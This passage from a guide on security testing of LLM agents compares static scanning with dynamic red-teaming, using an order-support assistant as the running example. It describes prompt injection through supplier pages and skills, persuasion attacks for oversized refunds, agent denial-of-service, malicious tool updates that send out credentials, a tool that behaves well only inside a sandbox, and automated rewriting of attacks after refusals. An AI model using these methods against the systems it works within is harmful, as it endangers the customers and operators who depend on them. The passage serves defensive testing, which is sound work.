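An attacker can also make an agent use so much memory or disk space that it stops working for everyone. The attacker's requests can look harmless, such as asking the agent to download and summarise a file, so the model may have no reason to refuse. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) describes AgentDoS, which searches for this kind of flaw.

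Whether the attack works depends on how long the agent keeps the data. Luo and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- The agent releases the data after one reply, so the attacker has to exhaust the memory or disk with a single request.
- The agent keeps the data until the chat session ends, so the attacker can build it up over many messages.
- The agent never releases the data, so the attacker can build it up over many sessions.

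One agent limited each download to 30 seconds, which capped a file at roughly 300 MB, and each session to about ten turns. But it never deleted the files, so an attacker could keep starting new sessions and downloading more files until the disk was full.

AgentDoS finds code that stores data in memory or writes it to disk. It checks the code that runs after a reply and the code that ends a session to see when the agent deletes the data. It drops any operation that the user cannot influence or that has a size limit. A language model then writes requests aimed at the remaining operations, and AgentDoS scores them by how close they get to those operations and how much memory or disk space they use. It sends the requests in one session or many, depending on how long the agent keeps the data. The oracle reports a flaw if the agent stops responding during the operation.

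Luo and colleagues tested 20 agents and found 36 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 16 of them. Fifteen of the vulnerabilities have CVE identifiers. They ran each agent on the minimum hardware it required, or on 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk if its makers specified no minimum. A larger server would take longer to fill, but that does not help much if the agent never deletes anything. AgentFuzz found only three of these flaws when the researchers directed it at the same operations, mostly because it did not favor requests for huge files over requests for small ones.

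### How much each part adds

All three teams removed parts of their tools and counted the vulnerabilities that remained. The parts do not match exactly from tool to tool, but the comparison is still useful:

| Part removed | AgentFuzz | ChainFuzzer | AgentDoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 365 | 36 |
| Starting requests or tool chains from static analysis | 19 | 63 | 31 |
| Feedback from traces to choose or repair requests | 26 | 96 | 25 |
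| Changes to requests or payloads | 25 | 132 | 16 |

Static guidance matters most for ChainFuzzer, which loses 83% of its findings without it, because there are too many possible tool sequences to find the dangerous ones by chance. It matters least for AgentDoS, which loses 14% of its findings. Getting an agent to download something is easy, but making the download large enough is hard, and a tool does this by observing the agent as it runs.

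### Agents that read code and test their suspicions

AgentFuzz and its successors follow a fixed procedure and use language models for particular steps. Some newer tools give an agent the whole repository and let it decide what to investigate. One example is Codex Security, which OpenAI released as a research preview in March 2026.

Codex Security clones the repository into a temporary, isolated container and builds a threat model of the application, covering where attackers can enter, what data is sensitive and which parts trust each other. The team can edit this model. The agent then scans the code commit by commit. OpenAI says the agent doesn't rely on fuzzing or matching known patterns. When it suspects a flaw, it tries to reproduce the flaw in isolation before reporting it. According to OpenAI, the agent runs commands or tests, records whether they succeeded, and attaches the output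 as evidence. It also proposes a patch for a person to review.

Codex Security does not start from a static scanner's report. In *Why Codex Security Doesn't Include a SAST Report* (2026), OpenAI argues that the hardest flaws usually come from security checks that do not guarantee what they appear to, rather than from data flow. The order-support assistant would have such a flaw if the developer moved the $100 limit into the refund code but compared it with each payment separately. A taint analysis would find a guard on the path and might report nothing. An agent that understood that the limit applies to the whole order could write a test that refunds $60 twice on the same order and see both payments go through.

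OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that the tool scanned more than 1.2 million commits in 30 days and found 792 critical problems and 10,561 high-severity ones. False positive rates fell by more than half during the trial, but OpenAI does not give the rates, so the drop could have been from 80% to 35% or from 10% to 4%. The named examples are real flaws with CVE identifiers, but they are in ordinary software such as the encryption library GnuTLS, so they are weak evidence of how well the tool would do on an AI application.

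The strength of a reproduction also depends on what the sandbox contains. OpenAI says Codex Security tests findings "where possible", and that it can test them in the running system only if the team sets up a suitable environment. In a bare container, it might only repeat the red team's direct $101 call to the refund tool, without involving the model.

### Where the combination breaks

The tester needs the source code, so they cannot use this method on a supplier's MCP server. ACaM has the same limitation. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that AgentDoS cannot directly test closed commercial agents.

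A tester without the full source can still use part of the method. VeriGrey (Zhang, Kang et al., 2026) records the sequence of tools an agent calls, without static path analysis, and writes variations on any injected text that produces a new sequence. Ordinary fuzzers look for new branches in the code, but an agent may run the same lines whether it is reading a recipe or a password file, so the choice of tools is a better signal. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks on agents, VeriGrey did 33% better with GPT-4.1 than a method without this feedback. It has to record the tool calls from inside the agent, which rules out many hosted services.

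The tester must also be able to install and run the application. All three studies used open-source agents that ran on the researchers' own machines. Adding the recording code took some manual work, which Luo and colleagues put at under ten minutes per agent. Setup would take longer for the order-support assistant, which needs the red team's dummy accounts and test data. Wu and colleagues note that missing credentials or a blocked network can make a real vulnerability impossible to reproduce, so a failed reproduction in a poor test copy is weak evidence that the vulnerability isn't real.

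The static half's blind spots also remain. Liu and colleagues checked a random sample of 83 dangerous calls that AgentFuzz had not reported and found one real vulnerability. The agent stored the attacker's text during one message and ran it during the next, which AgentFuzz missed because it tests only one message at a time. If the sample is typical, AgentFuzz missed about ten vulnerabilities among the roughly 794 calls it did not report. For AgentDoS, Luo and colleagues found two real flaws in a sample of 103 operations. The same calculation suggests that AgentDoS missed about 39 flaws among some 1,990 operations, more than the 36 it found. These estimates are very rough because each rests on only one or two cases, but they imply that the tools miss more than the papers' headline recall figures suggest.

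Even these estimates leave out any dangerous function that is not on a tool's list. ChainFuzzer's list covers system commands, code execution, web requests, page templates and database queries. ChainFuzzer would probably flag the assistant's database tool and the tool that fetches supplier pages. The list does not include refunds or outgoing email, so ChainFuzzer would not test for either of the red team's two main attacks unless the shop added both functions to the list and supplied the red team's oracles.

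## What each kind of test finds and misses

The results of two published comparisons seem to conflict on whether static or dynamic testing works better. In one, the static scanner TaintP2X found far more vulnerabilities than AgentFuzz, which uses static analysis to choose its targets and then attacks the running application. In the other, AgentFuzz easily outperformed LLMSmith, an older tool that searches the code for chains of calls ending in a dangerous function.

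| Tool | 35 known vulnerabilities | 20 installed applications |
|---|---|---|
| TaintP2X | 27 found | Not in the study |
| LLMSmith | 17 found | 10 real findings, 332 false |
| AgentFuzz | 7 found | 34 real findings, 0 false |

### Why the two comparisons disagree

The 35 known vulnerabilities come from He and colleagues, who built TaintP2X. Nineteen of them are in two libraries, LangChain and LlamaIndex. A library has no chat window of its own, so a dynamic tool has nowhere to send its messages until somebody builds an application around it. AgentFuzz could not analyse 23 of the 35 cases, and its score of 7 counts all of them as misses. The picture changes if those cases are separated out:

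| Cases | Number | TaintP2X found | AgentFuzz found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFuzz could not analyse the project | 23 | 17 | – |
| File access | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Everything else | 8 | 6 | 7 |

AgentFuzz probably missed the file-access flaws because its oracles check for other effects, such as code execution and database queries. On the remaining eight cases, it did about as well as TaintP2X. Each tool found flaws the other missed, and together they found all 12 cases that AgentFuzz could analyse.

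Some of the 23 failures may be due to how much effort went into the set-up. Two were in old versions of PandasAI, a data-analysis tool. Liu and colleagues, who built AgentFuzz, had tested PandasAI in their own study after adding recording code to each application by hand. According to He and colleagues, AgentFuzz and LLMSmith often failed to set up a test environment automatically.

LLMSmith scored low for a similar reason. It found 17 of the 22 code-injection flaws, against 18 for TaintP2X, but it does not cover the other types of flaw. The comparison counted only missed vulnerabilities, not false alarms.

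Liu and colleagues compared AgentFuzz with LLMSmith on 20 web applications that they could install and run. AgentFuzz's precision was 100% and LLMSmith's was 2.9%. AgentFuzz's precision is high largely because it is designed to report a flaw only when its test payload reaches a dangerous function. LLMSmith reported call chains without establishing that a user could control the value at the end. It also linked functions by matching their names as text, which created chains that did not exist, and it could not recognise developers' own guards.

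LLMSmith's poor result isn't representative of static scanning. Its list of dangerous operations had only three entries, which explains 16 of its 25 misses. The other nine involved calls that Python resolves only at run time. TaintP2X reached 68% precision on a different set of repositories, so a modern scanner would probably have done much better.

Liu and colleagues reported 97% recall for AgentFuzz, but they measured it against 35 vulnerabilities, 34 of which AgentFuzz had found itself. It probably missed about ten others, which would put its recall nearer 77%. That estimate rests on a single missed flaw, so its closeness to TaintP2X's 77.1% is a coincidence.

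Both studies were run by the makers of the winning tool, and the same is true of two later ones:

- Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, describe a tool that maps an agent's components, weaknesses and guards, then tests the suspicious paths in conversations of up to five turns. On Langflow, a program for building agents, AgentLens found 11 real vulnerabilities, AgentFuzz found 3 and the static scanner Agent Audit found none. On the coding assistant Aider, AgentLens found 8, Agent Audit found 3 and AgentFuzz found none.
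- Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, tested four newer agents that load skills. Their tool, TrustProbe, found 20 vulnerabilities. LLMSmith found 5 of these and raised 328 false alarms, and AgentFuzz found none in 57 hours. TrustProbe's recall was 100%, but only because its own findings were the reference set.

Makers know how to configure their own tool and tend to choose applications that suit it. The results may still be correct, but the rankings are weak evidence of which tool would do best on the order-support assistant. The reasons for the misses are more useful, because a team can check whether they apply to its own application.

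### What a finding proves

A static finding is a claim about many possible inputs. When a scanner reports the path from the model's reply to `db.execute`, the report means that some customer message might lead the model to write a harmful query, and that the scanner recognises no guard that would stop it. In practice, the model may never write such a query, or the database may reject it.

A dynamic finding covers only the inputs tested. The red team's refund attack worked in 11 of 200 conversations, using one set of tactics against one model version. If the oracle is sound, this proves that the attack is possible. But it does not show which other messages would work, or whether the cause is a missing check in the refund tool or a model that is unusually easy to manipulate.

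Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, a report on Tencent's open-source testing tool, divide security evidence into four kinds:

- Signature evidence is a known pattern, such as a software version with a published flaw.
- Semantic evidence comes from working out what code or a tool description means.
- Behavioural evidence comes from interacting with the running system.
- Statistical evidence comes from many repeated attacks.

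One paper argues that a test is valid only if it can produce the kind of evidence that the claim requires. It matches each kind of evidence to one layer of an AI system, from the servers up to the model, which is slightly oversimplified. For example, testing an assistant's $100 limit requires three kinds of evidence. Reading the code can suggest that nothing enforces the limit, a successful direct call for $101 proves it, and only repeated conversations show how often a customer could exploit the flaw.

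### What a clean result means

In principle, a clean static scan could be stronger evidence of security than any number of failed attacks, because a scanner that followed every possible flow of data and recognized every dangerous operation would find every dangerous path. Scanners for AI applications fall well short of this because they work from lists of operations and lose track of calls that the program chooses while running.

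*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how much a simple scanner can miss. The study searched 248,817 files from public MCP servers for text patterns and produced 4,719 findings. Kraishan checked 294 of the findings by hand and judged 56% to be real. He also read 120 files with no findings and found a real problem in two of them. Over 240,000 files had no findings, so if the 120 are typical, the scanner missed about 4,000 problems and found about 2,600. The number missed could be anywhere from about 1,200 to 14,000, but even the low end is substantial.

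A scan can also come back clean because of the scanner's settings. Promptfoo's scanner detected LlamaIndex's unvalidated SQL but left it out of the report. Schneider then added an instruction not to assume that databases and other services have proper access controls, and the scanner flagged the same code.

Different scanners also tend to flag different things. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared three scanners on a public collection of agent skills. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the skills, but 81.9% of those were flagged by only one. Passing one scanner is therefore weak evidence that a skill would pass another.

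A dynamic test can find a vulnerability only if its attack reaches the dangerous operation. Liu and colleagues sampled 83 calls that AgentFuzz did not report. Of these, 78 were operations whose input a user could not control, and four had strict guards, so AgentFuzz had no vulnerability to find in those 82 cases. AgentFuzz also found nothing on Aider, but Lv and colleagues report that none of its 30 starting messages led the assistant to a dangerous operation. A count of vulnerabilities alone would not distinguish these cases, so a report should also give the number of operations that the tests reached.

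A dynamic test can also miss vulnerabilities because of the attacking model. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) tried five models in each of two roles when testing vulnerable MCP servers. With GPT-5.4-mini planning the attacks, the tool triggered vulnerabilities in up to 88 servers. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in that role, it triggered almost none, even though the servers were equally vulnerable, because the model refused to write the attacks.

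*Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) found that fixed attack templates gave weak and uneven coverage across tasks, even against a small model. Passing a standard attack set mainly shows that those particular attacks do not work on the application.

### Weakness by weakness

The table below applies to teams that can read the assistant's own code and settings and run a test copy. Dynamic testing here includes calling the tools and the database directly, without the model.

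| Weakness | What static scanning can show | What dynamic testing can show | What a clean result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe use of model output | A path from the model's reply to a database, shell or similar operation | A message that gets a harmful command through | Static: no path the scanner could follow to an operation on its list. Dynamic: little, unless the test reached the operation. |
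| Excessive permissions | Broad permissions written in files | What the account can really do | Static: nothing about changes made by hand on the live system. Dynamic: a firm answer for each permission the tester tried. |
| Exposed credentials | Text that looks like a key or password | Whether a key works, or whether the model reveals one | Static: fair evidence for the files and key formats covered. Dynamic: very little, because an attacker may find a key in a file. |
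| Rules that exist only in a prompt | A rule with no matching check in the code | A direct call that breaks the rule, and how often the model breaks it | Static: little, unless the scanner compares prompts with tools. Dynamic: refusals in chat do not show that a check exists. |
| Multi-turn persuasion | Only the missing checks that make it profitable | A success rate per conversation | Static: nothing about the model's resistance. Dynamic: a limit on the success rate of the tactics tried. |
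| Indirect injection | Outside text that can reach the model, and the tools it could then misuse | Whether the model obeys text that arrives by the real route | Static: probably an incomplete scan, if the agent reads web pages. Dynamic: a limit for that text, route and model. |
| Leakage between users | Shared storage, or a query with no check on the user | One test user receiving another's data | Static: little, if the model writes the queries. Dynamic: covers only the accounts and data tried. |
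| Flaws in a hosted model | Nothing, because the provider keeps the model | Bad behaviour, but not its cause | Static: nothing. Dynamic: covers only the behaviour tested. |
| Changed behaviour after a model update | At most, that the settings do not fix a model version | A change in success rates when the team repeats its attacks | Static: the same result before and after. Dynamic: evidence about the old model only. |

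Static scanning is most reliable for flaws that are visible in the text alone. Kraishan checked findings by hand, and 93% of those about dependencies with no pinned version were real, compared with 38% for exposed secrets, 24% for over-broad permissions and 17% for command injection. The last three depend on how the program uses a value, which a text pattern can't show. Taint analysis does better on command injection because it follows the value, but it doesn't help when a scanner reports a dummy password in a test file as an exposed secret.

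Rules in prompts are easier to find than the table might suggest, if the scanner reads prompts. Schneider says it is fairly obvious in code review when a developer uses the system prompt for access control. The mistake is a natural one. Liu and colleagues found that the prompt in TaskWeaver, an agent framework from Microsoft, told the planner to reject requests with potential security risks, but they still exploited a vulnerability in the framework. Schneider recommends red teaming for the harder persuasion attacks, which need many styles or a long conversation.

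Static scanners do badly at recognising indirect injection from the text alone. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested a Cisco scanner that reads the list of tools an MCP server offers. It flagged 15.9% of the sessions with a tampered server and 16.3% of the harmless ones, so its alarms didn't help tell the two apart. It missed reworded instructions and couldn't detect changes to a tool's code.

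The results of dynamic tests for indirect injection depend on the route the text takes as well as its wording. Wang, Zhang and colleagues confirmed 104 vulnerabilities by putting their text in an installed skill. When they sent the same text as an ordinary user message, only 33 still worked. The agents' own instructions included a direction to follow installed skills but none to follow chat messages. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the 104 were all cases that had worked at least once as skills, and a fairer comparison would have repeated the skill attacks too. Even so, a red team that attacks the order-support assistant only through the chat window has not tested for injection through its supplier pages.

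Detecting a change after a model update takes more runs than finding the weakness did. Suppose the supplier-page attack's success rate rises from 3% to 6%. The team needs about 750 runs on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. With 200 runs on each, it would probably miss the increase, though a jump from 3% to 30% would be obvious.

Outside tools can change as well. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 MCP servers and found that 40.6% had changed their description or destination without changing their name or other identifiers. The registry does not record tool definitions, so changes to the tools would not show up there. Results from either kind of test can therefore go out of date while the shop's own code stays the same.

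### Could one kind replace the other?

The best argument for static scanning is that it examines the causes of vulnerabilities. Suppose the shop's developer moves the $100 limit into the refund code, restricts each database query to the current customer's rows, and allows email only to that customer's address. The refund and supplier-page attacks should then fail however the attacker words them and whichever model the shop uses. A team can check those three restrictions by reading code and settings, without estimating an attack's success rate. Scanning also needs few enough resources to cover thousands of repositories, including libraries that testers cannot attack in isolation.

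Tracing dangerous functions works only if the guards on them do what they appear to do. A refund check that looks at each payment separately, for example, would not limit the total refunded. Some harms involve no dangerous function, such as a reply that promises a customer money the shop does not owe. Many agents, such as coding assistants, also need broad powers to be useful, so the team has to know how often the model misuses those powers.

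The best argument for relying on dynamic testing is that it finds attacks that work, and only those hurt anyone. A good red team produces few false alarms, and developers can replay the attacks it reports. Dynamic testing can also cover parts whose code the developers can't see, such as the hosted model or a supplier's MCP server. As attacking agents become cheaper and more capable, they will try more routes than any human team could.

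A red team might fail to get an oversized refund only because the current model resists its prompts, and the next model might not. Calling the refund tool directly would reveal that the limit isn't enforced, but the tester has to know that the tool exists and that the limit matters, which usually means reading the code. AgentFuzz also needs the code to choose its targets, so its results don't show how well dynamic testing works on its own.

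A language model that reads the code and runs its own tests might eventually make the distinction between static and dynamic testing unimportant. Lv and colleagues tried a simple version of this on 20 known vulnerabilities in the personal assistant OpenClaw. Claude Opus 4.6 working alone found none in one attempt and two in each of two others. AgentLens, which combines the same model with a map of the application and staged tests, found 15 with no false alarms. Newer models are much stronger and would probably narrow that gap. But even a model that read code perfectly would need to run the order-support assistant to learn how often its hosted model follows instructions on a supplier's page.

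## Where each test runs, from design to production

Neither kind of test can replace the other, so a team has to decide when to run each. Suppose the shop wants its order-support assistant to tell customers where their parcels are. The courier offers an MCP server with two tools, one that looks up a parcel and one that redirects it to a new address. To connect the server, the developer adds an entry to the settings file, a few lines of code and a sentence in the system prompt. The change then passes through seven stages:

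| Stage | What exists to test | Tests that can run | Who reads the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | A description of the tools, data and permissions | Threat modelling | The developer and a reviewer from outside the project |
| Editor | The file the developer is working on | Fast static scans | The developer |
| Pull request | The proposed change and the rest of the repository | Static scans, a language-model review and a short attack set | The developer and the code reviewer |
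| Build | The assembled application with its outside packages | Scans of packages, model files and tool code | The developer and the security team |
| Staging | A running copy with test accounts | Direct tests of controls and a full attack campaign | The red team and the developers |
| Release | The exact version and settings about to go live | A comparison with what the team tested, and a short rerun | Whoever approves the release |
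| Production | The live application and its logs | Monitoring, plus attacks on a matching copy | On-call staff and the security team |

### Design

At the design stage there is nothing to run or scan, so the team works out who might attack the application and how. NIST, the US standards agency, rates this a high priority in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). NIST also suggests checking that the model does not make important security decisions without a person involved.

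The courier's server fails that check. It accepts requests from the shop's account, so it would redirect any parcel the shop had sent. A customer who talked the assistant into calling the redirect tool could have somebody else's kettle delivered to their own address. The shop only wanted tracking, so it can leave that tool out. Removing it now takes one conversation, but if the shop waits until after launch, many parcels could be misdirected first.

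The red team also gets its targets from the design review. The tracking notes typed by depot staff are a new way for outside text to reach the model, and reading another customer's delivery address is a new attacker goal.

### Scans on every change

Basic static scans are fast enough to run every time a developer saves a file. Agent Audit, the scanner by Zhang and colleagues, checked 22,009 lines of Python in 0.87 seconds. On the same code, Bandit took 0.90 seconds and Semgrep took 5.94 seconds. The code appears to be Agent Audit's own, and one codebase is weak evidence for comparing the tools' speeds.

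Agent Audit gets some of this speed by tracing data within one function at a time. It treats function parameters as untrusted, so it would probably flag `run_sql` in the assistant's code. If the developer then added a check in `answer`, which calls `run_sql`, Agent Audit would not take the check into account and would keep reporting the problem. A slower scanner that follows data between functions can run on the pull request instead.

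New findings can be hard to spot among old ones. Agent Audit can compare a scan with a stored baseline, so that a pull request shows only the findings it introduced. The team still needs a regular scan without the baseline, or weaknesses that existed when the baseline was stored will stay hidden.

A language-model review is slower but cheap for small changes. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that a low-cost model could review a tool's code in about 18 seconds for about half a cent. Reviewing a large repository with a stronger model would cost much more and might not find more vulnerabilities. *RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark of code scanners, records how many tokens each language-model scanner uses to compare detection per dollar.

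### A short attack set on some changes

Most changes to the assistant's code do not affect how the model responds to attacks. The team can therefore limit attack tests to pull requests that, like the courier change, alter the system prompt, a tool, the model settings or the code that assembles prompts.

Suppose the short set has ten attacks, most of them a single message, and the team runs each one 20 times. If each attempt uses 5,000 tokens and the model costs $5 per million tokens, one full run costs $5. If each attempt takes ten seconds and the team runs 20 at once, the run finishes in under two minutes.

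Twenty runs are enough to catch a jump in the supplier-page attack's success rate from 3% to 30%, but not a rise to 6%. The chance of at least one success in 20 runs is 46% at a 3% rate and 71% at a 6% rate, so a single success is weak evidence of a change.

A fixed test set also misses attackers who reword their messages. *REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) describes a tool that analyses each refusal, rewrites the attack and combines parts of different attempts. It needed a median of 24 messages per harmful behaviour, across 211 behaviours and five models. An earlier method needed up to 10,000, which would be impractical to run on every change. At 24 messages each, testing ten behaviours would take a few hundred.

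That figure comes from single-message attacks on bare models, which Dreadnode's agent also targeted. The search stopped as soon as a judge model accepted an attack, and the same judge produced the reported success rate. A judge that wrongly accepts 2% of failed attempts has a 38% chance of accepting at least one in 24. The team should therefore replay any attack the search finds and check it with the red team's own oracles before counting it as a success.

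### Build and staging

The build is the first point at which the team has everything it will ship, including the courier's server if the shop installs it as a package. NIST recommends scanning and testing outside models and components before using them. The team can also record a cryptographic hash of the server's code, a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes.

In staging, the assistant runs with dummy accounts, and the quickest tests should run first. One test calls the refund tool directly for $101. Another asks the courier's test system to redirect a parcel, which should fail if the shop has left out the redirect tool. Each takes a second.

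Automated tools that combine static and dynamic testing take longer. AgentLens, by Lv and colleagues, took an average of about 40 minutes to audit each of five open-source coding agents. It proposed an average of 14 attack paths and confirmed an average of 8.8 vulnerabilities per agent. Wu and colleagues report that ChainFuzzer took 3.4 hours and used about 6 million tokens per agent, and found its first vulnerability after an average of 19 minutes.

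Across the study, ChainFuzzer confirmed about three vulnerabilities per million tokens. At $5 per million tokens, that is about $1.66 per vulnerability and $30 per agent. Testing the assistant would probably cost less, because it has only a handful of tools, while the agents in the study averaged 50.

The cost per vulnerability will not stay that low. Wu and colleagues ran ChainFuzzer on agents with many weaknesses left to find. Once the team has fixed the first batch, the next run will cost about the same but find fewer. A later run that costs $30 and finds nothing is not a waste of money, but by then the team can't use the study's average to predict its own results.

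The red team's own attacks also cost money. The refund attack uses up to ten messages in each of 200 conversations. At 5,000 tokens a message, that is up to 10 million tokens, or $50. The whole campaign might cost less than $100 in model fees, but the people who write the oracles, read the transcripts and remove duplicates will cost far more.

### Release

At release, the main risk is that the team tested a slightly different version from the one it is about to ship. A script can compare the two in seconds, checking the model version, system prompt, tool list, hashes and the live database's permissions.

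The shop therefore checks the same permissions at design, in `setup.sql` and again at release. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* defends this kind of repetition, arguing that a safeguard works differently at each stage and that a gap at any stage can undermine the whole system.

### A schedule

The costs above suggest a schedule like this for the assistant:

| When | Tests | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
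| Every change | Static scans of code, settings, prompts and tool descriptions | Seconds, close to free |
| Changes to prompts, tools, model settings or prompt-building code | Short attack set | Two minutes, $5 |
| Every night | Short attack set, direct tests of controls, and a comparison of live settings with the approved ones | Minutes, $5 |
| Before each major release, and every few months | Full campaign | Several machine hours, under $100 in fees, days of people's time |

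The nightly run covers changes that never go through a pull request. Suppose a change outside the shop's code, such as a model update, makes the supplier-page attack succeed 3% of the time, and an attacker has already planted text on a page that ten customers' questions reach every day. The shop would then average 0.3 leaks a day. If it tests only once a quarter, the change will go unnoticed for an average of 45 days, long enough for about 14 leaks. With a nightly test that reliably caught the change, the shop would expect less than one leak.

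If an attack succeeds 3% of the time, 20 runs a night would miss it on about half of nights, so the team would have to combine results over a week or run that attack more often. It makes sense to use the extra runs on the attacks that would do the most damage.

### Triggers that need no code change

When a team switches to a new model version, the old attack success rates no longer apply, so the team should rerun the full attack set. Taint analysis of the unchanged code would give the same result, but the team should reopen any finding that someone dismissed because the old model ignored the attacker's text. It should also check whether the settings name a fixed model version. If a language model judges the attacks, the team should not update the judge at the same time, or it won't know which model changed the score.

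When a team adds a new document source, it should scan the source's settings and permissions. If the scanner works from a list of untrusted sources, the team should add the new source to that list. Besides planting attacks in documents, OWASP AI Exchange suggests forging a document's author or date to see whether the application trusts it more, and deleting a document to check that it disappears from the search index and any cache.

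**A tool server that changes.** If the courier rewrites a tool's description, the team has to scan the new text and rerun its attacks. Kan and colleagues tested an update that added an instruction to a tool's description, asking the model to make an extra call. Claude Code and OpenCode used the same model, but Claude Code made an extra call in 297 of 300 tasks and OpenCode made none. Upgrading or replacing the software that runs the agent is therefore also a reason to retest.

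A change to a tool's code can be harder to notice. Kan and colleagues had seven agent programs install a harmless tool, then updated it to do something extra, such as sending a file of credentials to an outside server. The updated tool kept its name and description and still did its job. The attack succeeded in 97.6% of tasks on average, because none of the seven programs checked the new code before running it with the old permissions. Prompt-injection tests would miss this attack because the model never sees the malicious code.

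They then tried checking each update:

- A language model reviewing the source blocked 98.3% of the malicious updates, but only 6.7% after the researchers disguised the code with an off-the-shelf tool.
- Running the tool in a monitored sandbox raised an alert in all 30 tests of malicious updates, disguised or not, and in none of the 30 tests of harmless versions. It missed a version that could recognise the sandbox and behave itself there.
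- Blocking updates that changed a lot of code did not work. A limit strict enough to stop all three malicious updates also stopped 22 of 40 legitimate ones.

Each sandbox test took about 113 seconds and cost $0.007. Testing the courier's server every week with ten different inputs would cost the shop under $4 a year and take about 16 hours of machine time. Kan and colleagues consider sandbox tests expensive for repeated checks because each run covers only one input, but the shop can afford them. The version that hid from the sandbox is a much bigger problem than the cost.

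Kan and colleagues conclude that a team should approve a particular version of a tool's code, not the tool's name. The recorded hash ties approval to a version when the shop installs the package. This doesn't work if the courier runs the server, because the shop never sees the code. The shop can instead compare the tool's descriptions each time it connects and limit what it sends, for example by passing a tracking number without the customer's name.

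When a new class of attack appears, the red team should add it to its set. When a scanner's maker adds a rule for it, the team should rescan all its code, because a file that passed last month may fail today. OWASP AI Exchange suggests keeping the attacks that the team left out because their success seemed acceptable. An attack that could only make the assistant write a limerick might matter more once the assistant can post publicly.

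### What production adds

NIST recommends logging, monitoring and analysing all of a model's inputs and outputs. The assistant's log should also cover tool calls and payments.

Suppose an alert shows that the assistant paid one customer $180 on a single order. The log shows that the customer pasted in a fake message from the depot saying the parcel had been crushed. The red team had never tried this tactic. The team can recreate the conversation with an invented customer, run it 200 times in staging, and search old logs for other customers who used the same tactic.

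Logs also show what the team forgot to test, without anyone having to be attacked. For example, they might show that customers often cause the assistant to track a parcel, fetch a supplier's page and then send an email, a sequence that no test has produced. The team can also use the logs to better estimate how often an outside page reaches the model, which it needs to turn an attack success rate into an expected number of leaks.

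Monitoring can miss attacks, so the team also has to learn from other people's incidents. NIST advises watching public databases of vulnerabilities and incidents, including those for machine-learning libraries. It also recommends deciding in advance when to stop using a model and go back to an earlier version.

### What official guidance and law ask for

Official guidance broadly supports testing throughout an application's life, although much of it was written with somebody other than the shop in mind:

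| Stage | NIST's guidance for AI models | OWASP AI Exchange | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Model the threats, including AI-specific ones | List agents, tools, data sources and inputs | Identify foreseeable risks |
| Development | Scan code and models, and consider automating tests | Test tool controls without the model | Test at any time, as appropriate |
| Before release | Test the model, with red teaming as one option | Attack the application with production settings | Test against metrics and thresholds set in advance |
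| Production | Scan and test often, mostly by automation | Rerun tests regularly | Use monitoring data to assess new risks |

NIST's AI guidance supplements its general framework for secure software development. It covers building models but not deploying or operating the systems that use them, so the shop has to adapt it. The guidance usefully recommends retesting a model after retraining or when new data sources are added. In March 2026, NIST still listed version 1.1 of the general framework as final, though it had published a draft of the successor, *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025). According to Farmer and Abutouq's *Cyber AI Profiles*, NIST's separate Cyber AI Profile recommends revisiting risk assessments more often as AI changes.

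OWASP's AI Testing Guide reached version 1.0 in November 2025, according to Soumya Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. It contains what OWASP calls repeatable test cases for the application, model, infrastructure and data. Practical DevSecOps' *OWASP AI Testing Guide Explained* suggests using it to plan threat models, scan dependencies during development and test for prompt injection before release. SoftwareSeni's *OWASP AI Testing Guide* reports that newer OWASP guidance, from April 2026, rejects red teaming only before release, because an agent's tools may have changed by the time the team finishes testing.

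None of this is binding, but the EU's AI Act is. It explicitly requires adversarial testing only from providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models. The duty took effect on August 2, 2025, and its text is in *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The shop uses somebody else's model, so the duty falls on that model's provider, whose tests will not cover the shop's refund tool.

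The Act has a broader testing duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Its *Article 9* requires testing during development as appropriate, and in every case before the system goes on the market. The article does not mention adversarial testing, but it requires tests to show that the system meets the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. These include resistance to attack, which a provider probably could not show without attacking the system.

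That duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on July 24, amended the Act to give stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, the date is August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

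The order-support assistant is probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act, because customer service for a shop is not among the listed uses. A CV-scoring system is high-risk, and its maker will have to choose "probabilistic thresholds" before testing begins. Article 9 requires only that the thresholds suit the system's purpose, so the maker has to decide what attack success rate is too high.

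## Deciding which findings block a release

No law sets a threshold for the order-support assistant, so the shop has to choose its own. By the end of staging, the team has seven reports. Static scanning found that model-written SQL reaches the database with no guard, that the database account can read and change every customer's rows, and that the $100 refund limit appears only in the system prompt. The red team reported the supplier-page leak, the refund granted after repeated requests, the direct call for a $101 refund, and the direct query for another customer's order.

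The team can respond to each finding by blocking the release, warning the developer and releasing anyway, scheduling a fix, or accepting the risk. Blocking suits a real weakness with a serious outcome, and a warning suits a finding that may be false. An unpinned dependency is a real weakness but seldom urgent, so the team can schedule the fix. The team can accept a minor risk, such as a user getting the shop's assistant to write a limerick.

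### Putting the findings in one list

Developers often need to combine results from several tools, which is hard when each tool has its own output format. The standards body OASIS (2020) gives this as the reason for SARIF, the Static Analysis Results Interchange Format. Simplified, the SQL finding might look like this in SARIF:

```json
{
  "ruleId": "model-output-to-sql",
  "level": "error",
  "message": {"text": "Model output reaches db.execute with no guard."},
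  "locations": [{"physicalLocation": {
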